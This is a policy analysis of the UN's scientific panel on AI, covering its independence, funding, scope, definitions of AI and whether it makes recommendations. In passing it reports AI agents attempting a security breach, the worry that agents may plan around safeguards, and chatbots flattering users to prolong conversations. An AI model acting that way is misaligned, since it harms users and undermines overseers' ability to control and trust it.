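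Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the Panel treated a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a fault in the models. The Panel did address the company's part in its press release, which says the "immediate lesson" is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. But it calls the way developers train agents the graver concern.

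Both explanations can be true, because the breach required both agents that would attempt it and defences that failed to stop them. If the main problem is weak oversight, regulators can use existing tools such as liability and security rules, but those tools may not be enough if the main problem is training. The Panel says it is not yet known whether today's safeguards will work on agents that can understand them and plan around them.

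### The November brief

In July, the Panel wrote in its preliminary report that developing AI had become such a massive effort that it might take coalitions of countries to pool the money, data and energy. Its second brief, in November, described cheaper options that are more useful to smaller countries. They can use existing systems, run or adapt open models, or build their own, including narrow systems for a single task.

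Besides a model, a country needs expertise, relevant data, effective institutions and the capacity to evaluate AI systems, according to *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary by the UN Innovation Network. The summary also describes test sets that countries develop with native speakers to check how a system performs in their own languages. According to Xinhua, the Panel found that data and the rules for managing it have the highest reuse value but attract the least investment. A government can adapt an open language model at modest cost with rented computing power and carefully chosen local data.

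The brief has newer figures on who uses AI than the July report. Boechat (2026), in *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems*, reported that 28.8% of working-age people in the global North used generative AI between April and June 2026, against 16.2% in the global South. About two billion people were still offline. Oversight is patchy even in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, where 83% of members have a body responsible for AI in the public sector but only 39% require a risk assessment before deployment.

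Xinhua also reported the Panel's claim that countries taking these routes can "sidestep many AI risks". That is true of some risks, such as depending on a foreign supplier that could cut off access, but less so of misuse. In July the Panel warned that people can strip the safeguards from open models and that developers cannot step in afterwards. And if a country chose a narrow crop-forecasting system, its citizens would still be exposed to scams and cyberattacks that criminals abroad carry out with more powerful AI.

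## Is the Panel independent enough, and is its scope right?

Maria Ressa told the General Assembly in June 2026 that the Panel's members had felt the pull of governments and of a research field that industry largely funds. That pull "does not disappear because 40 experts sit around a table", she said, according to UN Transcripts. The UN could also pressure the Panel, because UN staff organise its work and raise money for it.

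### Governments

The link that developing countries wanted would have let governments guide the Panel's administration and play a bigger part in nominating its experts. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for those countries, argues in a piece for the Council on Foreign Relations that governments accept an institution as legitimate when it responds to their priorities. Developing countries also had reason to want a say because most research on the effects of AI comes from rich, English-speaking countries, and experts who only summarise it could easily overlook everyone else.

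Richer countries opposed the link because it could have exposed the Panel to political influence. In June, France told the co-chairs that complete independence from both power and money was a precondition for their work. But rich countries also lose less from a ban on formal influence, because their universities and companies produce most of the research that the Panel reads, and three of their governments helped pay for the Panel.

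Members are UN "experts on mission", so they must promise not to seek or accept instructions from any government. The sign-off procedure gives some further protection. Bengio told the Assembly that each member could review the finished text and either approve it or have a disagreement stated at the end. No member had a veto, and none disagreed. A government that pressured one member could therefore have obtained a published dissent but could not have blocked the report. It might have had more influence during drafting, when a member can argue for softer wording without outsiders finding out.

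It is hard to say whether a formal channel would have made governments more likely to use the findings. At the IPCC, governments approve the text, so they cannot easily disown it. But the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, opposes the whole Panel, and a seat on an advisory council would probably not have changed that. Developing countries would have valued the channel more, but they already support the Panel. A simpler way to give them some influence would be to publish governments' written questions to the co-chairs and the answers.

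### Companies

Oweke counts four of the 40 members whose main job is at a large US technology firm, and adds that some of those firms have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own employees. The EU described a wider problem at the June briefing, saying that "many members" have ties to major technology companies, AI labs or national research institutes (European Union, *EU Statement*, 2026). It wanted safeguards to keep those organisations out of the Panel's internal discussions.

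Ressa described safeguards beyond the members' disclosures of interests, such as confidentiality arrangements and strict limits on who can attend meetings and see documents. These make it harder for a member's employer to follow the Panel's work, but outsiders cannot check how well the safeguards operate. The United Nations FAQ does not mention publishing the disclosures or keeping members out of discussions about their employers' products.

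Private firms build most leading models, so their employees also bring knowledge about those models that outsiders don't have. An employee who has run safety tests can warn colleagues about unreliable published results without revealing anything confidential.

Four members cannot outvote the other 36. They could have more influence in one of the seven working groups, which would average about six people if each member joined only one. The preliminary report does not show who sat in which group. Its text is not obviously friendly to the industry, though. The Panel writes that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill" and that dominant firms can charge excessive prices.

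Changing the Panel's membership would not change who pays for research. Industry funding skews AI research towards commercial uses, as Oweke points out, and even a panel of forty university professors could only summarise the research that exists. For example, the Panel's account of AI finding software vulnerabilities relies heavily on what Anthropic and Mozilla published about their own work. Anthropic built the model, and Mozilla used it to find flaws in its Firefox browser.

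Oweke's count also leaves out companies based elsewhere. Ukraine linked the Russian member to a state-owned bank. The United Nations record of the February vote does not name the bank, but Russia's largest state-owned bank is Sber, which also develops AI. The Panel's preliminary report lists Sber's GigaChat among the world's open-weight models and rates Sber's health assistant above a foreign rival. Nothing public shows who wrote those passages, and the Russian member may have had no part in them. If the Panel published its members' disclosures, readers could at least see which passages concern a member's interests.

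### The UN and the donors

UN bodies compete for donors' money and for a role in AI, and according to Oweke some lobby governments to strengthen their own mandates. Member states therefore wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical help. They also did not want to give the secretariat to ODET, the UN's digital technology office, and preferred to draw on a working group of all the UN bodies that deal with AI.

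They got part of what they wanted. ODET coordinates the secretariat, and its staff handle fundraising, logistics and communications. Nine rapporteurs came from other parts of the UN, including UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union and the human rights office.

The Panel's findings need no UN approval, and the secretariat does not direct its scientific work, according to the United Nations FAQ. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) states in a footnote that the drafting staff from the United Nations University answer to the Panel's members on content and language, but must follow the secretariat's timelines and share what they produce. UN officials can therefore probably see drafts, though they have no right to change them.

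Some passages favour the UN. The Panel assumes that the UN is "the foremost global forum on transboundary risks of this scale" and writes that the Secretary-General's proposed Global Fund on AI "may help" poorer countries. These passages do not show that officials interfered, since people who apply to join a UN panel probably think well of the UN already. But the Panel should argue for such claims, because its host benefits from them.

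The Panel says it could not have done its work without four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of the philanthropic network of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. The Panel does not give the amounts, and it names no AI company among its donors.

At the June briefing, Bengio asked governments to keep funding in-person meetings. A panel that relies on voluntary contributions has a reason to avoid offending its donors. Paying for it from the UN's regular budget would create a different dependence, on the United States, which is the largest contributor to that budget.

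### The American objection

The United States objected at the February vote, before the Panel had met or produced any findings. Its representative cited sovereignty and called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations. The representative argued that the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not "attempt to regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, also said that AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", as quoted in WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

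Spain, speaking also for Costa Rica, replied that AI makes countries depend on each other and so requires "governance frameworks that no State can build by itself". Uruguay, for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that there had been a vote and asked for international frameworks that include developing countries fairly. Guterres argued more narrowly that independent science would let every country take part in the discussion on an equal footing, whatever its level of technology.

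The United States is wrong to describe the Panel as regulation, because neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can make rules. The Panel also gives a chapter to human rights, one of the subjects the United States wants the UN to concentrate on. But Spain and Uruguay defended the Panel as a step towards international governance, which the United States says it opposes. Guterres gave a better answer, because a country can use shared evidence while rejecting shared rules.

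### What the military exclusion removes

The Panel's mandate excludes all military uses of AI, including lethal autonomous weapons, which governments discuss under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

The Panel reads the limit as also excluding chemical and biological misuse "to the extent that they concern military domain". If researchers found that a model could help users make a nerve agent, the Panel could report on the risk from terrorists but not from an army's weapons programme. This is a significant gap because states have run the largest known biological weapons programmes.

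Leaving out military uses matters less for evidence about what AI systems can do, because criminals and soldiers can use the same abilities. Bengio told the Assembly in June that the Panel could cover cyberattacks by criminals and terrorists. The preliminary report describes AI systems finding flaws in software that critical infrastructure depends on, and a defence ministry could learn a good deal from that description.

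The exclusion also makes it harder to explain why countries develop AI so fast. The Panel warns of a "race to the bottom" among companies and countries, and military advantage is one of the main reasons countries race. A government that wanted to slow the race would need to know how strong that motive is, but the Panel cannot assess it.

### One broad report or two?

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget and Dennis, 2024) proposed splitting the scientific assessment of AI into two tracks. The UN would lead a process on AI issues in general, and a separate assessment would focus on the risks of advanced AI. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, published the paper a year before the General Assembly created a single, broad Panel.

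There are good reasons to separate the broad report from the study of advanced AI. A broad report gives every country something it needs, but its authors must cover many subjects and satisfy many governments. A small group that studies only advanced AI can work faster and in more depth, though countries that do not build such systems may see little reason to take part.

In *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (May 2025), Oxford researchers assumed a single broad panel and looked for a structure that would combine scientific credibility with political legitimacy. They built on a draft resolution that covered AI's "opportunities, risks, capabilities, and impacts". The final resolution leaves out "capabilities", yet the Panel describes its mandate as covering the "state, risks and capabilities of AI". Including capabilities is reasonable, because nobody can assess a system's risks without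 knowing what it can do, but it increases the Panel's overlap with the International AI Safety Report.

In 2026, developing countries pressed for the Panel to have a broad scope. Danish, writing for the South Centre in April, wanted it to study who gains and who loses as AI spreads, and how poorer countries could get access to frontier models. India told the co-chairs in June that risks should not become the Panel's "sole focus". The United Kingdom asked how the Panel would avoid duplicating the Safety Report. Ressa replied that the Panel had used the Safety Report as an important source.

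The Panel and the Safety Report now provide roughly the two tracks that Pouget and Dennis proposed, but the division of labour between them is still unclear. The Panel chose loss of control, a subject at the centre of the Safety Report, for its first thematic brief. Its mandate covers all non-military AI, but it calls general-purpose systems "the main topic" of its preliminary report. The EU had asked whether the Panel would pay equal attention to robots, industrial AI and models that do not work with language.

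The report's broad scope limits its depth. The seven subject chapters share 18 pages and give the environmental effects of AI one bullet point, although the EU, Nepal and the United Arab Emirates all raised the subject in June. A broad annual report, supplemented by more detailed thematic briefs, still seems the right choice for a body that has to serve 193 countries. The briefs would add most on subjects such as the environment, which the Safety Report does not cover in detail.

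### Does the Panel leave out the people who build AI?

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the Panel's definition of AI hides the developers. The Panel defines AI systems as "machine systems that, broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio compares this with definitions from the OECD and from the EU's AI Act:

| Definition | Where the system's objectives come from | How it describes autonomy |
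| --- | --- | --- |
| OECD, 2019 | Humans define them | Systems are "designed to operate" with it |
| OECD, 2023 | Not stated; they may be "explicit or implicit" | Systems vary in it |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Not stated; they may be "explicit or implicit" | Systems are "designed to operate" with it |
| The Panel, 2026 | No mention of objectives | Systems have "varying degrees" of it |

Salvaggio thinks the wording matters because governments will use the report as a reference and may repeat its blind spot in their policies. Salvaggio also objects that the Panel's phrase "learn from experience" makes data processing sound like a human activity, and connects this language with Bengio's warnings about existential risk. Salvaggio argues that such warnings direct attention to what a system can do and away from the people who make it that way.

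The comparison is accurate, and other sentences in the report have the same fault. The Panel writes that chatbots "have developed sycophancy" (flattering users and agreeing with them) to prolong conversations. Chatbots acquire this habit when companies train them on human ratings that reward agreement. The Panel mentions that people prefer agreement, but not that companies chose to train on that preference.

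Elsewhere the Panel says clearly that many decisions about training data, safeguards and model releases "sit inside private firms". In the section on persuasion, it says that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable" and depends on choices made in development and deployment. It also says that teaching people about AI is no substitute for "developer responsibility". Salvaggio quotes a similar passage, which calls design and deployment decisions the main drivers of harm, but argues that much of the report undermines that claim.

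Salvaggio's criticism goes too far, because the Panel names developers' choices in several of its main findings. A definition of AI also does not need to specify who is responsible for it. The EU's AI Act defines an AI system without naming the developer, then defines "providers" separately and gives them legal duties. A government that copied the Panel's definition could do the same. The criticism works better as advice on wording, and the Panel could address most of it by adding that people design these systems and set their objectives.

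### Does the Panel inform or recommend?

At the June briefing, Bengio said that the Panel makes no recommendations because doing so would quickly politicise it. Ressa agreed that policy was the governments' job, but then said "we recommend, but you must create and implement policies". In the audience, the Group of 77, China and the Philippines asked for recommendations, while India and Switzerland warned the Panel against making policy.

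The preliminary report contains some policy recommendations. On chatbots that harm their users, the Panel writes that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems". This is a recommendation because it calls for a particular type of policy. The Panel cites no evidence that legal incentives would work better than alternatives such as public testing or voluntary standards. In the preceding sentence, the Panel follows the rule against recommendations. It says that banning all minors from generative AI would block useful educational and health applications and would not protect adults, which a government can weigh against the benefits of a ban.

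The other doubtful passage concerns talks between AI developers, governments and scientists. The Panel lists existing venues, calls them partial and ad hoc, and writes that a UN-based platform is "one promising option" for continuous talks. The wording is milder, and "one" leaves room for alternatives. But the Panel describes no other new option and does not compare the costs, so the passage works as a soft recommendation. That is awkward coming from a UN body when the United States already accuses the UN of overreach.

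The Panel uses a better method in its table on open and closed models. The table shows how much control each type gives outsiders and how well developers can prevent misuse, and lets readers choose between them.

In June, the EU and the United Kingdom asked how the Panel could, without exceeding its mandate, signal that governments need to act. One way would be to tie each finding to a goal a government might have. For instance, the Panel could write that age checks will not be enough if a government wants to protect adults as well as children from harmful chatbot responses. This would show ministers the limits of a popular policy without recommending a particular law.
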